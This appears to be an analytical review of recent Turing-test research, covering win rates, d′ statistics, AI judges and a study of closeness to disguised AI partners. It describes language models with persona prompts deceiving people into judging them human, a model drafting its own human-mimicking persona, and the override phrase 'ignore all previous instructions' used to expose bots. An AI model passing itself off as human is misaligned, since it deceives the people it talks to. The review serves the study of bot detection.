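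*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, added a replication with undergraduates and the newer model GPT-4o. With the same prompt, GPT-4o passed as human 77% of the time, against 71% for the human witnesses. This is better evidence than GPT-4's 54%, because the machine did at least as well as the people judged alongside it. The d′ is about −0.19, meaning interrogators were slightly more likely to judge a person to be a machine than to judge GPT-4o to be one.

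Zhao and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for a d′ near zero. Either nothing in the machine's messages sets them apart from a person's, or the interrogators overlook differences that are there. In the second case, a better judge could still identify the bot. Counting verdicts can't show which explanation is correct.

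## The San Diego tests that put a person and a machine side by side

GPT-4o had passed as human slightly more often than real people did, but in that test interrogators questioned only one witness at a time. Jones and Bergen then ran a test in which interrogators could compare a machine with a person directly. They released the first results in 2025 and published the full study in May 2026.

### How a round worked

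Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The students' average age was about 21, and the Prolific participants' was 39. Everyone was due to play eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order.

The interrogator's screen had two chat windows, one connected to a person and the other to a machine. The interrogator wrote first in both, and no message could be longer than 300 characters. The software delayed each of the machine's replies, based on the length of the reply and of the message before it, because instant answers would have given the machine away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which of the two they thought was human, marked their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. They then began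 the next round without learning whether they had been right.

Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages in each window, about four from each side. They published the transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 of the pairs to test AI models as judges.

The main machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the instructions for human witnesses, recent news, and things the other participants would know, such as the pay or the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character and the two models after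 trying five prompts and seven models.

ELIZA and GPT-4o with the short prompt were the weaker opponents. ELIZA was there to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Over four rounds, each interrogator met both persona models, one of the main models with the short prompt, and one of the weaker opponents.

### Win rates

The percentages below are win rates, so 50% means that interrogators chose the machine as often as the person. The last column converts the combined win rate into d′, where zero is chance and a positive number means that interrogators tended to be right.

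| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | All | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, as long as ELIZA's is. Both persona models passed with both groups. The rule is flawed because playing fewer games makes it easier to pass. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt won 32 of its 76 games with online workers, which isn't significantly below half, but with so few games its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 53%.

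The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this leniency, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, because its win rate was clearly above 50% only among the online workers. Its overall rate of 56% combines that result with a rate below 50% in the other group.

The students did better against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on things they shared with the human witness, such as current slang or where to get lunch on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 74 of 107 games.

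### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is a short time to divide between two conversations, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a fixed length of 15 minutes. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific and ran 396 games. The typical conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used the newer GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant.

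The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% win rate to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to longer chats alone, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a better comparison because they were tested at both lengths. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Both drops are consistent with more time helping interrogators, but they are small enough to be chance. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Any benefit from tripling the time was too small for interrogators to pick out the person reliably.

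### What interrogators asked and noticed

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking, for example, what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences; a game could fall into several categories. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined when he wrote about arithmetic and chess.

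Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on their face, so these answers may be easy to imitate.

Interrogators were right most often when they typed something odd, like random characters or nonsense words, or when they tried to override the model's prompt with a message such as "ignore all previous instructions". An override can work because a language model receives both its prompt and the other person's messages as text, and may follow an instruction in either. Weintraub had given similar advice about nonsense in 1991, when he said that typing gibberish would expose his program. A person will usually react to gibberish with confusion or a joke, while a model may have few examples of how to respond.

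Jones and Bergen are cautious about this result because few interrogators tried such things, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. The difference between the two groups gives some support to that caution. The students asked more logic and maths questions than the online workers, but they were also more accurate with every strategy except one, so their choice of questions can't explain all of their advantage.

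Interrogators mostly gave reasons to do with the witness's manner. They mentioned style, such as a typo or a phrase that sounded human, in 27% of cases, and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Others wrote that they could "just tell". Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators mentioned how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one in return, or picked a witness as the human for not knowing something that any AI should know. This last clue is useful only as long as models don't convincingly fake ignorance.

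People who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were no more accurate in either group, and the same was true in the 15-minute test. In their public GPT-4 test of 2023, Jones and Bergen had found that people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. Perhaps this was particular to people who sought out a Turing test website and played repeatedly. In the later study, the number of games played had a significant effect on accuracy among the online workers but not among the students. Students who thought they had been accurate generally had been, but the online workers couldn't tell how well they had done.

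### Why GPT-4.5 beat real people

Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed. The size of this effect is easier to see as d′, which needs a different formula from the one for two-party tests:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

In a three-party test, the interrogator forms an impression of each witness and picks whichever seems less like a bot. Both impressions vary from game to game, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one alone, and the formula corrects for this. The z value of 27% is about −0.61, which gives a d′ of about −0.87. LLaMa's −0.21 is close to zero, while GPT-4.5's figure is nearly as far from zero as ELIZA's but has the opposite sign.

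The interrogators did pick up a difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but they misread it. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. An individual interrogator couldn't have used this method without knowing which machine was in the test, because reversing the verdicts on ELIZA would have made 77% of them wrong.

Jones and Bergen explain the result by noting that interrogators can't observe humanness directly in a chat window, so they compare the witnesses with their own ideas of how people write and how AI writes. They choose the witness that better fits their idea of a person or worse fits their idea of an AI. A machine can therefore beat a real person if it is closer to the interrogator's idea of how people write. The mistakes about ELIZA fit this explanation, since several interrogators chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't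 expect of an AI.

One such misleading cue appeared in an experiment in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The judge typed a question, saw both answers together, said which seemed human and why, then asked another. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finnish would expose the model, because it makes up little of the text that models learn from and its everyday spoken form differs a good deal from the formal language. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

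In 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, the judge cited colloquial Finnish to explain the choice, always as a sign of a person. The judges were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose the answer with a missing comma and a slangy verb form over one that recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18.

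In older experiments of this kind, where a human outsider pretended to belong to a group, language had been the most reliable clue, because human impostors tend to stumble over local speech. ChatGPT didn't, which the judges hadn't expected. When the judges relied on the personal content of the answers or on what they knew of AI's technical limits, they were right somewhat more often than wrong.

This also answers an objection from Rahimov and colleagues, who argued about the earlier GPT-4 test that a machine can't logically do better than 50% and that interrogators score below chance only if the experiment was run badly. That would be true if interrogators always either knew the answer or guessed. But if many of them trust the same misleading cue, they will do worse than chance even in a well-run experiment.

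People chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which raises the question of whether it passed a test of being indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that if two people competed as witnesses, one might also seem more human because of their personality or way of writing. But GPT-4.5 played the same character in all 254 of its games, while the people it faced kept changing. The human equivalent would be one person playing 254 games against different opponents. Some people would probably do well at that, but the study did not test it.

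### The persona

Without the persona, both models lost to people more often than they won, so one could give much of the credit to the researchers who wrote it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train a model to behave like this without any prompt. They still find it revealing that the models didn't work out for themselves how to seem human when the short prompt told them what the test was. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that they might be better at appearing human than at figuring out how to do it.

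A newer model seems to have managed this second part. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. The prompt it wrote described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing fast on a phone. The character could forget details, dodge questions and be mildly sarcastic, but had to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue.

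The Finnish result is favorable to the model but hard to compare with San Diego's. The San Diego tests did not ask GPT-4.5 to plan a character before the chat, so the planning may have mattered more than the newer model. The Finnish sample was also small. With 33 definite verdicts, judges who could identify the model 60% of the time would quite often produce a result as even as 17 to 16.

Who wrote the prompt makes little difference to someone wondering whether a stranger online is a bot. Anyone who wants a bot to pass as a person can give it a character, and the Finnish prompt suggests they may not even have to invent one.

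The human witnesses were not given a persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. Youth alone can't explain the result, because the students were already close to that age and still lost 69% of their games to GPT-4.5. But the model's persona came from several rounds of trial and error, while the people had to guess what would convince a stranger. Coaching the human witnesses would make the contest fairer but less like ordinary life, where people don't practice convincing others that they are human.

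Writing style probably accounts for some of GPT-4.5's wins but not all of them, since interrogators gave it as a reason in only about a quarter of cases. Jones and Bergen also doubt that style can be the whole story. They argue that to win, a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it meets, and that slang and loose grammar couldn't achieve that alone. But casual writing could be enough if most interrogators chose whichever witness wrote more casually, because a machine that always writes casually would beat most people on that feature.

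### Interrogators with nothing at stake

The students got their credit and the online workers got paid whether or not they identified the human, and neither group had any training. Rahimov and colleagues think this makes the results unreliable. They point out that participants chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over the human about a quarter of the time, which raises doubts about how seriously people took the game.

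Some interrogators were probably careless, but that can't explain GPT-4.5's score. Suppose that every attentive interrogator caught ELIZA and the others guessed. Guessers are wrong half the time, so ELIZA's 23% win rate would mean that 46% of interrogators were guessing. Guessers would also have picked GPT-4.5 as the human in half of their games. For it to reach 73% overall, the attentive interrogators would have had to pick it about 93% of the time. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes good and bad machines look more alike, but it can't push a win rate above 50%.

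Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants switched between interrogator and witness, which may have confused them, and that experience with one machine could mislead them about the next. In their own three-party test, each person had one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and a right answer earned a bonus that doubled the pay of both the interrogator and the human witness. Interrogators identified the machine 71% of the time when it had a persona and 93% of the time (27 of 29 games) when it had none.

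These interrogators did far better than those in San Diego, but they also faced a far weaker machine. Llama 3.2 1B has about one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the LLaMa model in San Diego has 405 billion. A bonus may sharpen people's judgement, but this experiment can't show by how much. A fair test would use the same strong model for all interrogators and offer only some of them a bonus.

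Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies offer such rewards, recruit experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, and include practice rounds with feedback. Feedback might matter most, because the San Diego interrogators never learned which of their verdicts were wrong. Someone who took slang as a sign of a person in the first round had no reason to stop by the fourth.

### Games that the machine lost

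In two other three-party tests, interrogators identified the machine at least nine times in ten. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games of about seven minutes over WhatsApp, and the interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. They said they recognized it because it answered more intelligently than the person did. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that the model fails the test. People who were guessing would get exactly nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time, so these interrogators probably weren't guessing. But ten games are too few to measure their accuracy precisely, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to over 99%.

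*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. The study aimed to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, with students and staff at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The interrogator sat in one room with a laptop for each witness, and the human witness sat in another. The interrogator could take as long as they wanted before labelling one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%).

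Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' machines passed. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average, and almost none decided within five. They also object to the 15-minute San Diego version, because a fixed limit still cuts off interrogators who need longer. They note that the machines' lead was smaller in that version than in the five-minute games.

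Time is unlikely to account for most of the difference, though. The New Zealand interrogators had no time limit but used about as much time as the San Diego interrogators had in the longer test. The New Zealand group was right 97% of the time, while the San Diego group was right 41% of the time against GPT-5. The Finnish judges had no time limit either, and they did no better than chance. In New Zealand, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, but an effect would have been hard to detect because there was only one wrong verdict about the machine.

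The model and its prompt seem more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and Temtsin and colleagues had chosen it over GPT-4 because it cost less. Their prompt told it to play a student at the same university, but to answer "in formal language", in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. The formal language probably made it easier to identify, because interrogators often treat casual writing as human, and the San Diego persona used slang. San Diego's interrogators also identified GPT-4o, an older model without a persona, 79% of the time in five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, but the San Diego and Finnish results make that hard to believe.

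Unlike the San Diego team, they also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators identified the woman in only 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo fooled them 3% of the time and clearly failed by Turing's own comparison. GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled people 73% of the time, which is higher than the men's score, but its interrogators were different people in a different country, and their games lasted about a fifth as long as the man–woman games. Using Turing's comparison properly would require San Diego's interrogators to play the man–woman game as well.

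## The 2026 tests with transcripts, groups and AI judges

People who come across a bot online may be reading an exchange between two strangers or chatting in a group, and most are not questioning the bot to find out what it is. If they become suspicious, they can paste the conversation into a chatbot and ask whether a bot took part. Several studies from 2026 tested how well people and machines detect bots in these situations.

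### Reading other people's chats

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 people and ten AI systems as judges. Only one of the six tasks was a conversation. Two others used picture captions and one-word associations, and the remaining three were about vision. In the vision tasks, judges saw responses such as the main colour someone had named in a picture or the path a viewer's eyes had taken across it. People recognised between 50% and 63% of the AI answers in those three tasks.

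In the conversation task, two partners wrote to each other about set topics such as films, sport and video games, usually with up to 12 messages each. A partner could be one of 190 people or one of nine AI models. They didn't know which kind they were talking to, and nobody asked them to find out. Other people then read the conversations and judged who was human. They recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the AI ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.34 (a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 34%).

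Live interrogators had the same d′ against GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's two-party test of 2024, but the readers were judging much weaker models. The nine models included Facebook's BlenderBot and a version of GPT-3, both from 2020, and GPT-3.5, from 2022. Perhaps the readers did no better because they couldn't ask questions. The partners had also been chatting about films rather than trying to expose each other, so the conversations may have contained few clues.

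Readers took BlenderBot for a human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, but 49% of the time when it talked to a person. They took real people talking to each other for human 64% of the time. A human partner may say things that a simple chatbot can't answer sensibly, and gives the reader someone to compare it with. Longer conversations helped readers only a little, even at 48 messages.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-4o from 2024, on all six tasks. They scored judges by averaging the share of human answers and the share of AI answers identified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. With GPT-4o, judges scored between 44% and 56%. In San Diego, interrogators who could question both the same model and a person had identified the model 79% of the time.

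*Stephanie2* (2026) describes a smaller test with more recent models. Evaluators read short chats and said which of the two parties was the AI, or that it was unclear. They correctly identified GPT-5.2 64% of the time in an older chat system and 50% of the time in a new one designed to think and wait between messages as people do. Because the remaining answers include "unclear" as well as mistakes, 50% does not mean chance performance. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was identified less often than GPT-5.2 in both systems. The ranking is uncertain, with fewer than 500 judgements across six combinations of model and system, but it is another sign that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at imitating people.

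### AI systems as judges

In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge. To pass, the machine had to be fooled by whatever would fool a person, which would suggest that it recognised minds the way people do. A machine that was better than people at spotting bots would fail the test, but it would be more useful to someone who wants help spotting them.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, William Hager and three colleagues gave AI judges 557 of the paired conversations from San Diego and asked which of the two witnesses was human. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, while several older or smaller models did no better than chance.

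The best score, 89.4%, belonged to GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Detectors of this type estimate how likely a language model would have been to produce each word, and treat very predictable text as a sign of AI. GPTZero did about equally well whether or not the machine had a persona prompt. The other judges did not:

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had one |
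|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Original human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The middle column includes ELIZA and GPT-4o, which were weak opponents, so the persona doesn't explain the whole drop. But when the bot had a persona, as deceptive bots are likely to, even the best language model was right less than 60% of the time. The language models identified ELIZA every time, while GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns typical of modern language models, was right about it only 59% of the time.

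These results help explain why the people in San Diego did poorly. GPTZero's score shows that the transcripts, even those with persona bots, contained differences between bots and people that the interrogators missed or misread. Ordinary chats may contain fewer, because these interrogators were trying hard to expose the machine. Hager and colleagues also point out that the best AI judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output.

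Zhao and colleagues found that AI judges improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. More than 3,800 people and both models judged pairs of short answers, one by a person and one by AI, to questions about stories involving irony or deception. GPT-4 did worse than people. When asked to find the human's answer, it usually picked the AI's (d′ −1.11), because it took length as a sign of a person and the AI's answers were longer. GPT-5, judging answers written by GPT-5, reached a d′ of about 2 whether it was looking for the human or the AI. People reached 0.77 when looking for the AI and 0.27 when looking for the human.

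GPT-5 correctly treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of AI and typing errors as signs of a person. But the features it named when explaining its verdicts only partly matched those that predicted them. People's explanations matched their choices better, although they judged less accurately. A chatbot's verdict on a suspicious message may therefore deserve more trust than its explanation.

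A result from October 2026 seems to contradict all this. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. Judges who are reluctant to accuse anyone could also produce a count this low, so it doesn't establish that chatbots can't recognise each other.

The judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* knew that one conversation in each pair involved a machine and had to choose, so they couldn't be reluctant to accuse. Opus 4.6's score there corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. If a judge with that sensitivity met one participant at a time and wrongly accused only one human in 200, it would catch only about 7% of the bots. A judge with no ability could also catch 7%, by accusing 7% of participants at random, so the result is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The number of bots matters too,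 since three catches would be 30% of ten bots but 3% of 98.

Other differences could have the same effect. A chatbot judging its own live conversation has only the evidence its own questions draw out, whereas the judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* read chats in which a suspicious person had asked the questions. A chatbot may also believe a partner who claims to be human unless its prompt warns that the partner could be lying, and giving the partner a persona prompt makes detection even harder. Caution seems the most likely main cause, because it can reduce the number of bots caught to almost zero even when the judge's ability to detect them is unchanged.

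Zhang and colleagues tested a much simpler judge, a classifier trained on labelled examples and given just one sentence at a time. It correctly labelled 67% of AI sentences and 65% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.8, more than double that of the people who had read whole conversations. BlenderBot, the hardest model for people to catch, was the easiest for the classifier. But the classifier did slightly worse than people on models missing from its training examples, which is the situation someone faces when they meet an unknown bot online.

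### Groups

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed roles of interrogator and witness. The study put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four, where everyone had an assumed name and could write at any time. After three minutes, all four, including the models, had to say which of the others were human without knowing how many to expect.

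People were right in 72.1% of their judgements. They identified 65.8% of the humans, and exactly half of the partners they judged to be human really were. They therefore mistook as many AIs for humans as they correctly identified humans, so their mistakes, which also include the humans they missed, add up to the total number of humans. Since 27.9% of the judgements were mistakes, 27.9% of the partners were human, and a participant who called everyone an AI would also have scored 72.1%.

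Yet the participants did better than chance. The same figures imply that they labelled about 75% of the AIs and 34% of the humans as AI, a d′ of about 1.1. That is slightly better than the 0.87 of the "Human or Not?" players, but 17 people are too few to show that groups make detection easier. The AI participants were worse than the human participants at identifying the humans. They too were judging live conversations without knowing how many bots were present, so their result fits better with the seven chatbots' failure than with the high scores on transcripts.

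People in the teams that Yan and colleagues studied did no better than chance at telling bots from humans. They were working on a shared task, such as creative writing or discussing an ethical dilemma, and weren't looking for bots. In the Turing Hotel, the whole purpose of the conversation was to find the humans. This difference in attention could explain much of the gap in accuracy, though the people and the models also differed.

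Yan and colleagues also found that a computer could classify the teammates very accurately from their messages. People tended to suspect teammates who replied fast, wrote fluently or seemed to follow a script, but these impressions had little to do with who was an AI. Individual scores clustered around zero, so the average wasn't hiding a few people who were very good at spotting AIs. People who knew more about AI were not detectably better.

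Participants rated their AI teammates slightly lower than their human ones for humanness (5.10 against 5.40 on a 7-point scale) and for trust (5.22 against 5.47). So people can evidently feel slightly differently about bots and humans even when they can't tell which is which.

An older experiment appears to show people doing worse than chance. In 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame had people talk to humans and bots on a social network, and the participants misidentified accounts 58% of the time. This figure also depends on the mix of accounts. If four accounts in five had been bots, and people had called about 32% of bots and 28% of humans AI, as Yan and colleagues' participants did, they would have been wrong about 60% of the time because they usually assumed an account belonged to a person.

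Speech is still much easier to judge than text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had 397 people listen to recorded conversations, most of them less than a minute long, and say whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners took the nine voice systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems scored close to people on logic and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They were recognizable by their rigid rhythm, misplaced stress, and lack of "ums" and breaths, all of which a text chat hides.

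### What makes judges more accurate

Comparing a person with a machine should help on mathematical grounds alone, because two witnesses provide more evidence than one. GPTZero was right 77.4% of the time when it labelled one conversation at a time and 89.4% of the time when it compared pairs. If it had no preference for either answer, the first score corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, from which signal detection theory predicts 86% for pairs. Most online conversations don't come in pairs, however, and where bots are rare, most accusations at 77% accuracy would be false.

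Comparing two witnesses also increases the effect of a judge's mistaken idea of what people sound like. Interrogators in San Diego were right only 27% of the time about GPT-4.5 with its persona. By the same theory, judges with equally misleading impressions but only one witness would be right about 33% of the time. With a second witness, the judge's impressions are more likely to decide the answer, whether or not they are accurate.

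Live questioning produced the largest improvement in Zhang and colleagues' study. They built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5, then decided which was which. The judges were always right, even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines. Some judges asked about family and feelings, and the model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program. The speed and length of its replies may also have given it away. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that there were only ten conversations. Guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so the judges could clearly recognise the model, but their true accuracy might have been as low as about 70%.

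Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, Llama 3 70B from 2024, after disabling the safeguards that make it refuse questions. In 188 trials with 28 people, judges no longer got every answer right, though they made fewer mistakes in longer conversations. The live judges could both ask questions and compare two witnesses, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. San Diego's interrogators could also do both, but they still usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

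A shared background may have helped the San Diego students do better than the online workers, but the students were also about 18 years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference. In Finland, a shared language misled the judges.

The evidence on whether experience with AI helps is mixed. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. The 33 AI experts in Zhang and colleagues' study recognised more AI-written text than other people did, but no more human text. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's answer, but not at finding the human's answer in the same kind of pair. In San Diego, chatbot use made no difference. All of these studies compared people who had chosen how much to use AI and who may have differed in other ways.

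Zhang and colleagues tested whether practice helps by telling judges after each trial whether they had been right, then testing them again without feedback. The judges improved slightly, but too little to rule out chance. They had seen few examples, though, and the researchers' classifier did no better than the judges on conversations when it was given equally few. People might also improve with hundreds of marked examples, at least against the bots they had practised on.

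## The Freiburg experiment on closeness to a disguised AI

Tobias Kleinert and colleagues at the University of Freiburg in Germany measured how close people feel to a bot they take for a person, which detection tests don't do. For *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (January 2026), they had 492 students exchange answers to a series of questions with a stranger. Some of the strangers were characters that a language model had invented.

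### Six real students and six invented ones

The experiment used the Fast Friends Procedure, which helps two strangers feel close quickly by having them both answer the same increasingly personal questions. The Freiburg version took place in writing and lasted about 15 minutes. Participants introduced themselves, then answered eight questions and read their partner's answer to each. Some groups made small talk about their favourite season or a new flavour of ice cream. Others had to say when they had last cried in front of someone, or what they would change about the way they grew up.

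The partners' answers were written before the experiment began. Twenty students had answered the questions in a laboratory, knowing that someone else in the room would read their answers afterwards, and the researchers randomly selected six of these students' sets of answers. They generated six more sets in February 2024 with PaLM 2, a Google language model, using a one-sentence prompt to invent six typical students aged 25 and answer as each of them.

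Kleinert and colleagues took several steps to make the exchange seem live. Participants could take part only between 4 and 9 p.m., when other students could plausibly be online. They spent 50 seconds in a virtual waiting room while the site appeared to search for a partner of the same gender. After five of the eight questions, they waited another 3 to 10 seconds, as if the partner were still typing. After the other three, the answer appeared at once, as if the partner had finished first. Participants learned the truth by email two weeks after data collection ended.

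The researchers measured closeness by showing participants nine pictures of two circles, one for the participant and one for their partner. The circles overlapped more in each successive picture, and participants chose the one that best matched how close they felt, which gave a score from 1 to 9. They did this after the introductions and again after the eight questions. A longer closeness questionnaire gave similar results. The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the participants handed over the maximum, so the game was little use for comparing groups.

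In the first study, all 322 participants read that their partner was human, and the researchers varied the source and the type of question. The second study used only the personal questions and crossed source with label. It combined 164 people from the first study with 170 new ones, who read that their partner was an AI. Both studies ran at the same time, from March to June 2024, so the difference between the labels can't come from collecting one group's data later than the other's.

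### How close people felt

The table gives the average closeness in all six groups. Kleinert and colleagues don't report the final scores of the two AI-label groups, but their overall averages imply about 3.69 and 3.74. The scores before the questions are the final scores minus the published increases.

| Label | Questions | Source | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Small talk | Students | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
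| Human | Small talk | PaLM 2 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Human | Personal | Students | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Human | Personal | PaLM 2 | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| AI | Personal | Students | 2.66 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| AI | Personal | PaLM 2 | 2.72 | 3.74 | 1.02 |

When participants believed they were exchanging personal answers with a human, they felt closer to PaLM 2's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). If the source made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 3% of experiments (p = 0.028). With small talk, the students scored higher, but not significantly (p = 0.091). The researchers had predicted that humans would score higher with both kinds of question, and by a wider margin with the personal ones. Averaged over both kinds, neither had a general advantage, with the AI scoring 4.15 and the students 4.08.

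The AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both sources. But participants still felt about a point closer to their supposed AI partner at the end than at the beginning.

The "Before" column weakens the case that PaLM 2 did better than the students. At the time of the first rating, everyone in the first study had read the same label and seen the same set of introductions. PaLM 2 had written the introductions for the real students too, so that names, ages, towns and subjects would match. The source of the eight answers couldn't yet have affected anyone. Even so, the group about to read PaLM 2's personal answers started 0.37 higher than the group about to read the students'. That difference must be due to chance in who ended up in which group, and it is more than half of the final gap of 0.63.

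The rest of the gap arose because closeness grew by different amounts, 1.33 against 1.07. The published margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be chance. The small-talk groups started 0.37 apart in the other direction, which accounts for most of the real students' lead in small talk.

Kleinert and colleagues decided in advance to compare only the final scores. They reasoned that the first rating already reflected people's impressions of the introductions and, under the AI label, their attitudes to AI, which the study was meant to capture. That is a good reason not to subtract the first rating when comparing labels, but it doesn't apply to two groups that had the same label and introductions. When the researchers compared the increases, averaged over small talk and personal questions, they found practically no difference between AI and human partners. PaLM 2's personal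 answers produced the largest increase of the six groups, so they may well have had an advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker than a comparison of 4.48 with 3.85 suggests.

### "Only when labelled as human"

The article's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". To show that the AI's lead depends on the label, the researchers need to test the difference between its leads under the two labels. In the table, PaLM 2 leads the students by 0.63 under the human label and by about 0.05 under the AI label, a difference of about 0.58. Finding that the first lead is significant and the second is not wouldn't be enough, because that could happen even if the label had no effect on the AI's lead.

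The researchers tested whether PaLM 2's lead over the students depended on the label (the interaction between source and label), and the result was not significant (p = 0.155). Their figures are compatible with a true difference in the lead between labels of anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.4. Under the AI label, PaLM 2 could have been half a point behind the students or 0.6 ahead, which would be nearly its whole lead. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the label mattered. If the true difference were 0.58, an experiment of this size would find it significant only about three times in ten.

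The paper's title is easier to defend as a claim about honest labels. Participants rated closeness at about 3.74 when they knew a program had written the answers and 3.85 when they knew a student had. So the AI did no better than the human when both were labelled honestly, however the label affected its advantage. This is also the comparison that matters to a company that has to disclose its chatbots.

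The label effect, averaged over both sources, is better supported because it compares 164 people with 170. Kleinert and colleagues removed six people from the first study for doubting that the exchange was live, but they list no such exclusions from the AI-label groups. Including those six would have lowered the human-label average from 4.17 to about 4.06 at most, if all of them had been answering personal questions and had chosen the lowest score. That drop couldn't explain the whole effect, but it might have made the effect too small to be statistically significant.

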